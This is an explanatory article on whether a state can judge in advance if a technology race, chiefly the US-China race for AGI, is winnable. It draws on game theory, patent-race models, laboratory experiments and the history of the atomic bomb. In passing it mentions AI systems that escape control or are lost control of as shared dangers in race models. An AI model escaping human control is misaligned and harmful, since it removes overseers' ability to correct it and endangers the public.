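# Can a State Tell in Advance Whether It Can Win a Technology Race?

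## What does it mean for a technology race to be winnable or futile?

A technology race is a competition in which the first to develop a technology gains an advantage that the second does not. During the Second World War, the United States believed it was racing Nazi Germany to build the atomic bomb, and in the 1950s it raced the Soviet Union to develop long-range missiles and satellites. The main present-day case is the race for advanced artificial intelligence. The usual contestants are the United States and China, and the goal is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can replace people at most mental work, or superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all of it.

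Technology races differ from the build-up of existing weapons, the subject of most scholarship on arms races. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, distinguish "quantitative" races, in which states build more of the arms they already have, such as warheads, at a fixed level of technology, from "qualitative" races, in which they compete to make something new. The rewards of a qualitative race tend to come all at once, because the first state to finish a new weapon may gain a great deal of power. Developing the technology can also cause a disaster, as when a Soviet biological weapons laboratory released anthrax in Sverdlovsk, so states have to trade speed against safety.

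A government facing a technology race has three broad choices. It can race by speeding up its own project. It can sabotage the rival's project, damaging or delaying it by anything from a computer attack to an air strike. Or it can cooperate by agreeing with the rival on joint restraint. Its choice depends heavily on how it judges its chances of winning. A race is *winnable* for a state if its chance of finishing first is high enough to justify the cost and risk of racing, and *futile* otherwise. The same race can be winnable for the leader (the side that will probably finish first if both carry on as they are) and futile for the follower.

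### Three questions inside one word

Someone who calls a race winnable has usually taken a position on three questions: whether anyone can build the technology, which side is closer to it, and whether finishing first brings a lasting advantage. Answering one doesn't settle the others. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly separates the American case for racing into three claims of increasing strength. The first is that an AI system could in principle give a superpower dominance over the world. The second is that the United States can build such a system soon enough to justify the investment. The third is that trying to build it is still the best bet after rivals have reacted. According to Mateusz, advocates of racing mostly argue about the third claim and assume the other two.

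*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives each question its own variable in a model of two states that must either race towards superintelligence or pause. The first variable is the capability gap between the states. The second is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (coming first brings no extra benefit) to 1 (winner takes all). The third is doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. These need separate variables because a wide capability gap helps the leading state only if superintelligence is achievable. When the doubt rises from 0.1 to 0.2, pausing becomes the rational choice in a wider range of cases, because neither state can be sure that racing would lead to superintelligence.

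The question about lasting advantage is probably the easiest to skip. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, spell out what would have to be true for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Capability would have to leap, because if it only climbed, other states could run their own projects and stay roughly level. The new system would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to strike back. Mateusz doubts that even a large margin of power would be enough, and points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States failed to impose its will on far weaker opponents. The atomic bomb is an awkward precedent too. The United States finished first, the Soviet Union then built an arsenal of its own, and Washington did not attack to stop it. (With AI there is not even agreement on a finish line: Kreps, Brundage and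 colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, use no single definition of the race, and Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likens it to a contest of several events.)

### Winning and being better off

A state can win a race and still have reason to wish that nobody had run it. Game theory helps explain how. A game is a table of what each side gets for each pair of choices. An *equilibrium* (or Nash equilibrium) is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched shops would drink alone. So a game can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium is not necessarily good for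 anybody.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies this to two identical countries developing AGI. Each country either races or holds back, keeping to a slower and safer pace. One country is certain to reach AGI first and earns A, while the other earns B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either races, both lose c, which represents the accidents, misuse or war that racing makes more likely.

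Take A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.2 and c = 1. The average payoffs are then as follows, with the state's own payoff first in each cell and the rival's second:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| State races | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

A state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7.4 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 2.6 if the rival races. So both race and get 5, though each would get 6 if both held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game devised by the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate rooms, each of whom does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if both kept silent.

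Each country has an even chance of finishing first whether the race is slow or fast. Even the winner does worse in the fast race, getting 9 instead of 10.

Now raise the shared cost c from 1 to 4 and leave everything else alone:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 6, 6 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| State races | 4.4, −0.4 | 2, 2 |

If the rival races, the state should still race (2 beats −0.4). But if the rival holds back, the state now does better by holding back too (6 beats 4.4). There are two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which neither does, and both countries prefer the second. This is a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt. Doubt about each other keeps the countries from the better outcome. With these payoffs, a state should hold back only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will.

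One game gives way to the other when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2.4 in this example. This is the extra chance of finishing first that a country gets by racing alone (0.3), multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second (8). If the cost rises to 9, the winner of a fast race is left with 1, which is less than the loser of a slow race gets.

There is no agreement on which table fits AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that the trust dilemma does. They reason that if superintelligence would be a decisive weapon, racing for it invites an attack from the rival, losing control of it could be fatal, and whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home. The main difficulty, they concede, is that a state will still build the system if it sees a 10% chance of catastrophe from doing so and a 20% chance that the rival will build it otherwise. Their case for restraint therefore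 works only if a state can believe that its rival will hold back too.

The answer also depends on whether a state can lower the danger by restraining itself. In Abraham and colleagues' game, it can't once the other country is racing. The cost c falls on both countries regardless, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume the opposite in a model of competing firms that they think may also apply to the United States and China. The risk in their model depends on how far the most advanced project is ahead of safety work, so a leader can reduce it by pausing, without anyone's agreement. At low risk, the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study is for both to race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk, mutual racing is no longer one.

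The outlook is worse when states can sabotage each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-round game between the United States and China in which each can also sabotage the other. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but in equilibrium both choose sabotage. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or a system that escapes control.

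### How a lead turns into a chance of winning

The tables above simply assume that a country which holds back while its rival races has a 20% chance. To get from a lead to a chance, economists use a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the two sides' performance into each side's probability of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, list its uses, which include patent races, lawsuits, wars and sport. The version that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for technology races is the logistic form:

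chance that side 1 wins = e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2))

Here k1 and k2 are the performance of the two sides, e is the constant 2.718…, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Dividing top and bottom by e^(m·k1) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−m·(k1 − k2))), so the chance of winning depends only on the lead, k1 − k2, multiplied by m.

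Suppose side 1 leads by 0.2. If m = 1, the exponent is −0.2, e^(−0.2) is about 0.82, and the leader's chance is 1/1.82, or 55%. If m = 20, the exponent is −4, e^(−4) is about 0.018, and the leader's chance is 1/1.018, or 98%. The same lead therefore leaves the follower with a nearly even chance of 45% when m = 1, but only 2% when m = 20.

When decisiveness (m) is 0, the contest is a pure lottery, and as m grows without limit, the side with the higher performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is a new version of an existing one. Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could say how much progress an extra year of effort would bring. By 1942 the range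 had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast roughly how long the work would take, and Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness.

This reading is plausible, though they admit that m is hard to quantify, and their evidence for it is how certain scientists and officials sounded at the time. Any government that wants to use the formula faces the same problem. It can learn something about k2 by counting a rival's laboratories, researchers and budgets, but those counts won't settle whether the difference between k1 and k2 matters much.

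### Where futility begins

A race is not necessarily futile for a follower with a 2% chance of winning, and it can be futile even at even odds. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer 1989) shows why with a worked example. Two sides compete for a prize under the logistic formula, with decisiveness set at 0.04 and each unit of effort costing 1. The prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. In equilibrium, the side that values the prize more spends about 66 and the other spends nothing.

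The side that gives up still has a 6.7% chance of getting the prize, which might fall to it anyway if, for example, the rival's project fails and ordinary research at home succeeds. With a prize of 100, that chance is worth 6.7. If the side instead matched its rival's spending of 66, it would have an even chance, worth 50, and would lose 16 on average. So it gives up, even though it could have had an even chance of winning.

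Now suppose the prize is also worth 400 to this side, and the rival's effort stays at 66. Matching that effort brings 200 − 66 = 134, while giving up brings about 27, so the side should run. With the same rival and technology, the race would be futile unless the prize were worth more than about 137 to this side.

The test has the same form as the threshold in Abraham and colleagues' game. Racing makes sense if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second, exceeds the cost and the added risk. Suppose a crash programme would raise the follower's chance from 2% to 10%. If first place is worth 1,000 more than second, the improvement is worth 80. The programme makes sense at a total cost of 50 and is futile at 100, although the follower would probably lose in both cases.

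The harm a state would suffer if its rival won therefore matters as much as its odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly explain the spread of nuclear weapons this way. Argentina and Brazil had the technical means to build a bomb but stayed out of a race in which everyone knew how far behind they were. North Korea, a weaker state with far more hostile relations, pursued the bomb anyway. The comparison is loose, since North Korea had no chance of being first, but it suggests that a government's view of the stakes can outweigh the knowledge that it is far behind.

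## When does a lead decide a race before it ends?

In Hirshleifer's contest, each side chooses its effort once and then finds out who won. A technology race runs for years, and either side can look at the other's progress and stop. A leader is therefore more likely to win than the gap alone would suggest if the follower is about to give up, and a follower is less likely to win if the leader never will. In the 1980s, economists worked out the consequences for patent races, in which firms compete to make the same discovery and the loser gets little or nothing.

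### Why a tiny head start can be enough

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues tried to explain why some patent races stay competitive while others are won with little contest. Their simplest model has two firms. Each pays a fixed cost per year while it does research and can't go faster by spending more. Its *hazard rate*, the current chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if it hasn't already, rises with its experience. One firm starts a little earlier than the other, and each knows how much experience the other has.

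The result also assumes that a firm with no rival would make a profit on average, that two firms would each lose money on average if both kept going until one made the discovery, and that a firm that stops can't come back.

Since both firms gain experience at the same speed, the late starter stays behind for as long as both keep going. It could still win, because discovery is partly luck, and if it started only a month late its chance would be nearly even. Yet in the model's only equilibrium it quits at once. The argument runs backwards from a later date:

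1. At the start, carrying on against a rival that also carries on loses money. With enough experience, it becomes profitable. Suppose that for two firms this close together the break-even point comes at three years.
2. The leader gets there first. From then on it expects a profit even if its rival never leaves, so it will never quit.
3. The follower is still a month short of breaking even, and it now faces a rival that will never quit. Carrying on would lose it money, so it leaves.
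4. Now go back one month. Both firms can see that the follower is about to leave. The leader will put up with another month of losses, because it will soon be alone. For the follower, the chance of a lucky discovery that month isn't worth the month's cost, so it leaves now.
5. The same reasoning applies to the month before, and so on back to the start.

This is *preemption by a small lead*, known in the literature as ε-preemption after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. It depends on whether the follower can ever become the favourite, and hardly at all on the follower's chance of winning.

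Step 4 assumes that neither firm can bind itself in advance. If the follower could commit itself to keep researching whatever happened, the leader might drop out despite being ahead, because its rival would never quit. Fudenberg and colleagues exclude such commitments as empty threats, since a firm would want to break one when the time came. That is reasonable for firms, but a government that has staked its prestige on a programme may find it harder to back out, so a follower's public vow to keep racing could be somewhat credible.

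### A race that stays open until the first breakthrough

The follower in this model can win by luck, but it can't take the lead while the race is still going. Fudenberg and colleagues make that possible by splitting the research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary breakthrough before it can start on the final invention, and everyone learns of the breakthrough when it happens. A follower that makes the breakthrough first takes the lead, which they call *leapfrogging*.

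Some numbers show what this does. Let the prize be 100 and the discount rate 0.05 a year. In each stage, a side that is working has a breakthrough rate of 0.2 a year, so a stage takes five years on average. Work costs 10 a year in stage one and 5 a year in stage two. (With constant rates, experience within a stage doesn't count, so the two sides are level until one of them has a breakthrough.)

Every value below comes from one rule. While a side waits for something to happen, the interest on the value of its position must equal what it expects to gain per year, net of its costs. For a side alone in stage two, with a position worth v, this means

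0.05 × v = −5 + 0.2 × (100 − v)

The last term is the yearly chance of finishing times the gain from finishing. Solving for v gives (0.2 × 100 − 5) / (0.05 + 0.2) = 60. With a rival, the denominator also includes the rival's yearly chance of finishing, because the rival's success can also end the race.

| Position | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in stage two | (0.2 × 100 − 5) / (0.05 + 0.2) | 60 |
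| Both in stage two | (0.2 × 100 − 5) / (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2) | 33.3 |
| In stage one, rival in stage two | (0.2 × 33.3 − 10) / (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2) | −7.4 |
| Both in stage one, loser of the stage quits | (0.2 × 60 − 10) / (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2) | +4.4 |

A side still in stage one after its rival has moved on to stage two has an even chance of catching up before the rival finishes, and then an even chance of finishing first. It would therefore win 25% of the time if it carried on. But a breakthrough would only bring it level with the rival, and that position is worth 33.3. At a rate of 0.2 breakthroughs a year, the chance of drawing level is worth 6.7 a year, less than the 10 a year it costs to stay in the race. Carrying on is worth −7.4, so the side quits.

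While both sides are in stage one, each expects the other to quit if it loses the stage. A breakthrough therefore brings a position worth 60, the race is worth +4.4 to each side, and both stay in. The first breakthrough comes after two and a half years on average, by which time the loser has spent an average of 25. The race was open until then, but the breakthrough decides it, because continuing is now futile for the loser. The winner still needs another five years to finish.

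These figures depend heavily on what each side expects the other to do after losing the stage. If neither would ever quit, the side that reached stage two first would have a position worth (0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 33.3 − 5) / 0.45 = 48.1 instead of 60. At the start, the race would be worth (0.2 × 48.1 − 0.2 × 7.4 − 10) / 0.45 = −4.1 to each side. The race is therefore worth entering only if each side expects its rival to quit after falling behind. The leader also has a reason to publicise its breakthrough, since its position is worth more if the follower quits, and a follower that hasn't heard about the breakthrough will keep running.

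The stakes can also keep the follower in the race. If the prize is worth more than 137.5, the follower expects to gain by continuing, so it carries on. A state may also fear the rival's victory itself. Suppose that victory would mean a further loss of 100 for the follower. If the follower quits, the rival finishes after five years on average, and the discounted loss is 80. If it carries on, the same arithmetic gives a loss of about 72. It should therefore carry on, as it should whenever the loss from the rival's victory would be more than about 47. Firms in a patent race don't normally face such a loss, but states often do, which is probably the main reason to doubt that a rival government would quit as readily as a firm.

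Fudenberg and colleagues also examine a version in which experience does count within stage one. Depending on the costs and rates, the follower quits at the start, stays for the whole stage, or stays until a certain date. In the last case, the follower quits once the leader has enough experience to stay in the race even if leapfrogged. A breakthrough would then leave the follower still competing with the leader, so it may no longer be worth pursuing.

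### How quickly the leader can see

Leapfrogging can happen without luck. In the third model of Fudenberg and colleagues, progress is certain, but a follower can still catch up because the leader learns about its efforts late. The race is a fixed number of steps long. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees its rival's move only when the period ends. The length of the period is therefore the *monitoring lag*, the delay before one side detects the other's action.

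Suppose the prize is worth 100, and moving one step in a period costs 5 while moving two costs 20. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are tied, each has an even chance of winning.

In equilibrium, both sides randomise. The leader would like to save money by taking one step, but if the follower knew this, it would spend 20 on a sprint for an even chance of winning 100. If the leader always took two steps, the follower would quit, and the leader would then be wasting money. The leader therefore takes one step 40% of the time, which makes a sprint worth exactly its cost to the follower (0.4 × 50 = 20). The follower sprints 30% of the time. It therefore sprints against a leader taking one step in 12% of races and wins half of those, or 6% of all races. The follower's expected payoff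 is zero, and the leader's is 80.

A follower two or more steps behind quits, because even if it moved at full speed while the leader moved slowly, it would still be a step behind, and that position is worth nothing. Two firms that are level both move at full speed, provided the finish is close enough for the prize to cover the cost.

The shorter the lag in news about a rival, the smaller the gap a follower can hope to close. If news arrives once a year, a follower may keep racing from a year behind, measured at the leader's normal pace. If it arrives every six months, the follower keeps racing only from six months behind. As the lag approaches zero, a tiny lead again decides the race, because a leader that sees every burst of effort at once can match it, and a follower that knows this won't try to catch up.

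So better intelligence about the follower should settle a race sooner, and secrecy should prolong it. The follower has more reason to hide its work. But the model probably overstates how hopeless the follower's position is. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that this position can be worth something if discovery is uncertain enough and the lag is long. Most technology races between states seem to meet both conditions.

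### Who tries harder

When firms can choose how hard to work, the stage models predict that the leader works harder. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) analyzes a race in which progress involves no luck. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and the rival can affect the winner's behavior only in the first stage. A player can win because it is closer to the finish, values the prize more, or is more patient.

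In their second paper, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), progress is partly random. The main model represents the state of the race with a single number, as in a tug-of-war. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. The same holds under certain conditions when the model represents each competitor's distance from the finish separately. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find the same pattern in a two-stage race. The leader does more research than the follower, and both increase their efforts if the follower catches up.

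The two-stage example helps explain the pattern. A side should work harder when success would improve its position more. If both sides carry on after the first breakthrough, the leader would gain 52 by finishing (from 48 to 100), while the follower would gain only 41 from a breakthrough (from −7 to 33). If the follower catches up, both positions are worth 33 and either side would gain 67 by finishing, so both have reason to speed up.

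The follower has less reason to try, so it tends to fall further behind, which gives it even less reason to try. Economists call this *increasing dominance*. A small lead can grow into a large one even if neither side quits, and the sides compete hardest early, while they are close.

### How a follower can come back

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing what experience does. In the stage models, a side that has not completed a stage has nothing to show for its work, and chance events within a stage have no memory. Doraszelski gives each firm a stock of knowledge that keeps producing chances of discovery even when the firm does no new work. The hazard rate is

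λ × current effort + γ × (knowledge)^ψ

where λ and γ (lambda and gamma) measure how much present and past work matter. The exponent ψ (psi) sets whether extra knowledge brings steady returns (ψ = 1), diminishing ones (below 1) or increasing ones (above 1). Knowledge can also decay, as when researchers leave.

Only a firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off, because its past work continues to give it a chance of success. With steady returns, the follower outspent the leader and the gap closed in every usable case of the 729 that Doraszelski solved by computer. With increasing returns, the follower always outspent the leader in only 13% of cases, because it may not try to catch up until it has built up some knowledge of its own.

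A follower can catch up in knowledge and still be more likely to lose the race. In one simulation with steady returns, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge at which both firms eventually settle, and the follower starts with none. The follower has a 14% chance of winning if the race ends almost immediately, and a 28% chance over the full course of the race. The leader can risk easing off because it is still likely to win, even though the follower works harder throughout.

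Doraszelski's result differs from that of Fudenberg and colleagues partly because their models assume different costs. In the 1983 model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms pay a fixed amount every year to stay in the race, so a follower with poor prospects saves money by leaving. In Doraszelski's model, the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, so some effort is always worthwhile and nobody quits. A state that has to maintain a huge plant to stay in the race is more like the firms in the 1983 model, while one that can keep a small team going is more like those in Doraszelski's.

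The other part is whether past research helps without new research. Doraszelski concedes that if it didn't, the leader would have more reason to keep working, and the pattern would shift back towards increasing dominance. That may be the more natural assumption for a large engineering project, where past results produce nothing unless people are still working on it.

Doraszelski cites studies of high-end computers and disk drives, which found that firms behind the frontier tried harder to innovate, and of the chemical industry, where firms raised research spending when their rivals did. Doraszelski also cites the race to sequence the human genome. The company Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998 from well behind. The project moved its target date forward from 2005 to 2003, and Celera had a draft in 2000. Doraszelski calls this a win for Celera, which overstates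 the result, since the two sides announced their drafts together. But it does show a late starter closing a large gap against a leader that was speeding up. Doraszelski admits that research on such races is sparse, and firms that compete over successive product generations have reasons to stay in that they wouldn't have in a one-off race.

A follower can also gamble. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, models two competitors who can each advance safely at a steady pace or make a risky move that may put them well ahead or set them back. In the basic version, only the side in front can win the prize. If both play safe, the gap never changes and the follower cannot win.

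The follower therefore takes the risk however poor the odds are. Imagine one that is a year behind and has a method with a one in ten chance of gaining two years, which otherwise loses it six months. On average the method sets it back by three months. It is still better than working steadily and staying a year behind, and if it fails the follower can quit. (Skimping on safety can be a gamble of this sort.)

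Liu finds that the follower still quits once the gap is large enough. The gap it will tolerate grows with the size of the prize relative to the running cost, and shrinks as the gamble gets worse. If the gamble's outcome is almost certain, the tolerable gap falls to nearly zero and a tiny lead again decides the race. If the gamble is somewhat better on average than steady work, a leader that would otherwise play safe will also take it when the follower is close to quitting, hoping to push the follower out.

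### What people do in laboratory races

Industry data rarely show who was ahead, by how much and what each firm knew, but experimenters can set all of this in a laboratory. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers in an experiment where investment didn't guarantee progress. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support. Contrary to its predictions, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not become one-sided as the gap widened. Tied competitors did invest more near the end, as predicted, but this may only reflect a general habit of investing more as the race went on.

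The results in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) look much better for the theory. The experiment used a variant of the step-by-step race of Fudenberg and colleagues. In eight sessions in Montreal, 94 people played ten races each against changing opponents, for a total of 470 races. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. In each round a player could invest nothing, buy one point for 0.2 or buy two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each got a bonus point, which represented what firms learn from each other's research. Players started level or with a gap of two or four points, and they could see all their opponent's moves in earlier rounds.

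Whoever started in the lead won about 95% of the time. Long races started near 0 points and short ones near 8.

| Position in the round | Theory | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The theoretical figures for leaders and followers apply to gaps of two points or more, but the averages also include rounds with a one-point gap, in which both should randomise.

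Kassab and Xie conclude that behaviour in their experiment agrees with the theory. It does in order, since people invested most when level and least when behind, but not in amount. In theory, a follower two points behind should have invested nothing. Followers instead kept buying almost a point a round, in races that the starting leader nearly always won. Leaders, who should have eased off, invested about 50% more than predicted, perhaps because their opponents were still competing. So the lead did decide these races, but usually without making the follower stop.

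Followers got better at stopping with practice. In sessions that began with the long races, their average investment fell from 1.10 in the first half to 0.95 in the second. In sessions that began with the short races, it fell from 0.97 to 0.59. Few governments get to practise on ten races, as these participants did. However, the prize was worth only five Canadian dollars and a point could cost as little as five cents, so some followers may have kept investing because quitting was boring.

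Persistence like this is common in laboratory experiments. In a 2018 review of contest experiments, Sheremeta reports that people generally invest more than the theory predicts, but that most of the comparisons it predicts hold, including the *discouragement effect*, in which the weaker side cuts back. That effect fits the behavior of Kassab and Xie's followers well. It is harder to reconcile with the behavior of Zizzo's followers, although the element of luck may have given them more reason for hope.

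None of these experiments can settle the dispute between Doraszelski and the stage models. Kassab and Xie's players raced under rules that make a lead decisive, so the results show how people respond to such rules, but not whether research on a given technology follows them. The industry studies are more direct evidence on that question.

### From firms to states

The political scientist Vally Koubi applied this work to governments in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998). In Koubi's model, the country that is ahead in developing a new weapon spends more on it than the country that is behind, and both tend to spend more when the laggard draws level. Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern for firms.

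Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, shows how much of the superpowers' rivalry had moved into research. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for about half of the world's military spending but about 80% of its spending on military research and development. Between 1981 and 1987, the American defence budget rose by 38% in real terms, while its research component doubled from $21 billion to $42 billion. During those years the United States started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme for shooting down missiles, which might have made Soviet nuclear weapons much less valuable.

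A doubling of research spending fits a close race, but it could also have come from a leader trying to pull away or a follower trying to catch up. Telling these apart would require both countries' yearly research budgets and a record of who was ahead in each technology at the time, but the Soviet Union kept its military budget secret.

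## Why does a state learn its chances only by spending?

To estimate its chance of winning, a state has to learn about both its rival and the technology. Even if the Soviet Union had published its research budget, nobody could have worked out from it whether missile defence was possible. A state learns about the technology mainly by doing research. It learns faster from a large project than from a small one, but a large project costs a great deal and is harder to hide.

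### Learning at the pace of the effort

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a new weapon is feasible. If it is, a full-scale programme has a 30% chance of succeeding each year. If it isn't, no programme will ever succeed. The government runs the programme at full scale for two years without success. How likely should it now think it is that the weapon is feasible?

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. The odds that the weapon is feasible start at 1 to 1. Two years of failure are certain if it is impossible and have a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if it is feasible. The odds therefore fall to 0.49 to 1, which is a probability of 0.49/1.49, or about 33%.

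Now suppose the government works for two years at a tenth of the scale, with a 3% chance of success each year if the weapon is feasible. The probability of two failures is then 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94 for a feasible weapon, so the belief falls only to 0.94/1.94, or 48%. The government has learned almost nothing, because a programme that small would probably fail even if the weapon were feasible. It would take more than 23 years of failure to lower the belief to 33%.

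Those 23 years at a tenth of the scale would cost slightly more than two years at full scale. So if the chance of success is proportional to spending, working slowly delays the evidence without making it cheaper.

*Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) models a research race in which firms learn this way. If a feasible technology yields success at a rate λ, then t years of failure by one firm multiply the odds that the technology is feasible by e^(−λt). If two firms work at the same rate and each can see that the other has also failed, the multiplier is e^(−2λt), so they lose confidence twice as fast. In the government's case, two years of failure by both sides would lower its belief from 50% to 19%.

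In the model, a firm should quit when its belief that the project can succeed, multiplied by the success rate and the value of the prize, falls below the running cost. With a prize of 100, a success rate of 0.3 a year and a cost of 10 a year, the break-even belief is 10/(0.3 × 100), or just over 33%. A government working alone would give up after two years, having spent 20. If it could also see a rival's failures, it would give up after one year, having spent 10.

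*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) likewise finds that firms cut their research as failures accumulate, and that the number of competitors affects how fast their beliefs change. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* gives cold fusion as an example. In 1989 two scientists in Utah announced that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, most of them failed, and research tapered off. These laboratories could learn from one another because they reported their failures, whereas a government racing to build a weapon normally hides its failures.

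### How much uranium?

The early history of the atomic bomb shows how much cheap research can reveal. One of the main unknowns was the *critical mass*, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In May 1939, the French physicist Francis Perrin published the first numerical estimate, about 40 metric tons, or 12 with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back into the material. But Perrin was calculating for natural uranium oxide, not the enriched uranium that a bomb needs, as Reed points out in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*. Emery-Xu and colleagues presumably took their upper figure of 44 tons from Perrin's estimate, since 40 metric tons is 44 American tons. If so, their range compares two different materials.

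In early 1940 Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen with pure uranium-235, the rare isotope that splits most easily. Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass. They put rough numbers into it and got about 600 grams. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) describes them looking at each other, stunned.

Their calculation took little time and almost no money, and it changed the British government's view of the bomb, but it was wrong by a factor of more than 70. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms and traces the mistake to the fission cross-section, a measure of how readily a neutron splits a nucleus. Frisch and Peierls assumed a cross-section of 10 units, while the modern value is 1.2, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison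 to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021). They could have learned that 10 was far too high from an American measurement published in 1939, but they seem not to have known of it.

James Chadwick, the British physicist who discovered the neutron, did know of it and suspected that it was too low, so he had the cross-section measured at Liverpool in 1940 and 1941. *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that by mid-1941 the MAUD Committee, which the British government had set up to study the bomb, put the critical mass at about 11 kilograms. A draft of the committee's report reached Washington in July and, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, quickly dispelled the disappointment that an American report had caused a few days earlier. In October, Chadwick told two American visitors that pure uranium-235 had a 99% chance of producing an explosion.

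So a fairly small effort had largely shown that a bomb was possible in principle, provided someone could supply pure uranium-235. But the Americans had to build the plants to find out whether anyone could make enough of it in time to use in the war. The Manhattan Project, their bomb programme, cost nearly $2 billion and employed almost 130,000 people at its peak.

Even then, the critical mass remained in doubt for years. Chadwick reports that many of the nuclear measurements behind the estimates were uncertain by more than 25–50% at the start of the project, and often by less than 5–10% in 1945. As the measurements came in, the estimates swung widely. The mood of the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, swung with them, because each change affected how much material the plants would have to produce. Substantial amounts of enriched uranium arrived only in late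 1944 and 1945, so the scientists did most of the design work before they could test a critical mass directly.

Germany spent far less, and its leading nuclear theorist seems to have remained unsure how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. When Werner Heisenberg, then interned in England, heard about Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, he doubted that it was a nuclear bomb because he couldn't imagine the Americans obtaining two tons of uranium-235. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) reports that he had given figures from ten kilograms to several tons on various occasions. But an anonymous report to the German army in spring 1942 estimated 10 to 100 kilograms, a range that includes the modern value. Germany therefore had the right order of magnitude three years before Hiroshima, without anything like the Manhattan Project's spending.

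### What outsiders can count

A state learns little about its rival from its own research. Suppose the weapon is certainly feasible and the state has a 30% chance of success each year. It has an even chance of finishing first if the rival's programme is the same size, and about a nine in ten chance if the rival's programme is a tenth of the size. The state cannot find out which situation it is in from experiments in its own laboratories.

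The state must look abroad for that information, and it will find large projects more easily than small ones. A large project needs sites, electricity, money and specialist staff, which outsiders can try to count, while a small one can fit into a university department.

Suppose a government considers three possibilities equally likely: its rival has no project, a small one or a large one. In a year of looking, its intelligence service has a 10% chance of detecting a small project and a 90% chance of detecting a large one. If it finds nothing, the probability of a large project drops from 33% to 5%, while the probability of a small project rises to 45% and that of no project to 50%. The government can now be fairly sure that the rival has no large project, but it has learned little about whether the rival has a small one or none.

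That gap in the state's knowledge matters because a small project can produce the idea that makes a large one worthwhile, as Frisch and Peierls's work did. The rival may have been learning for years by the time it builds something big enough to see.

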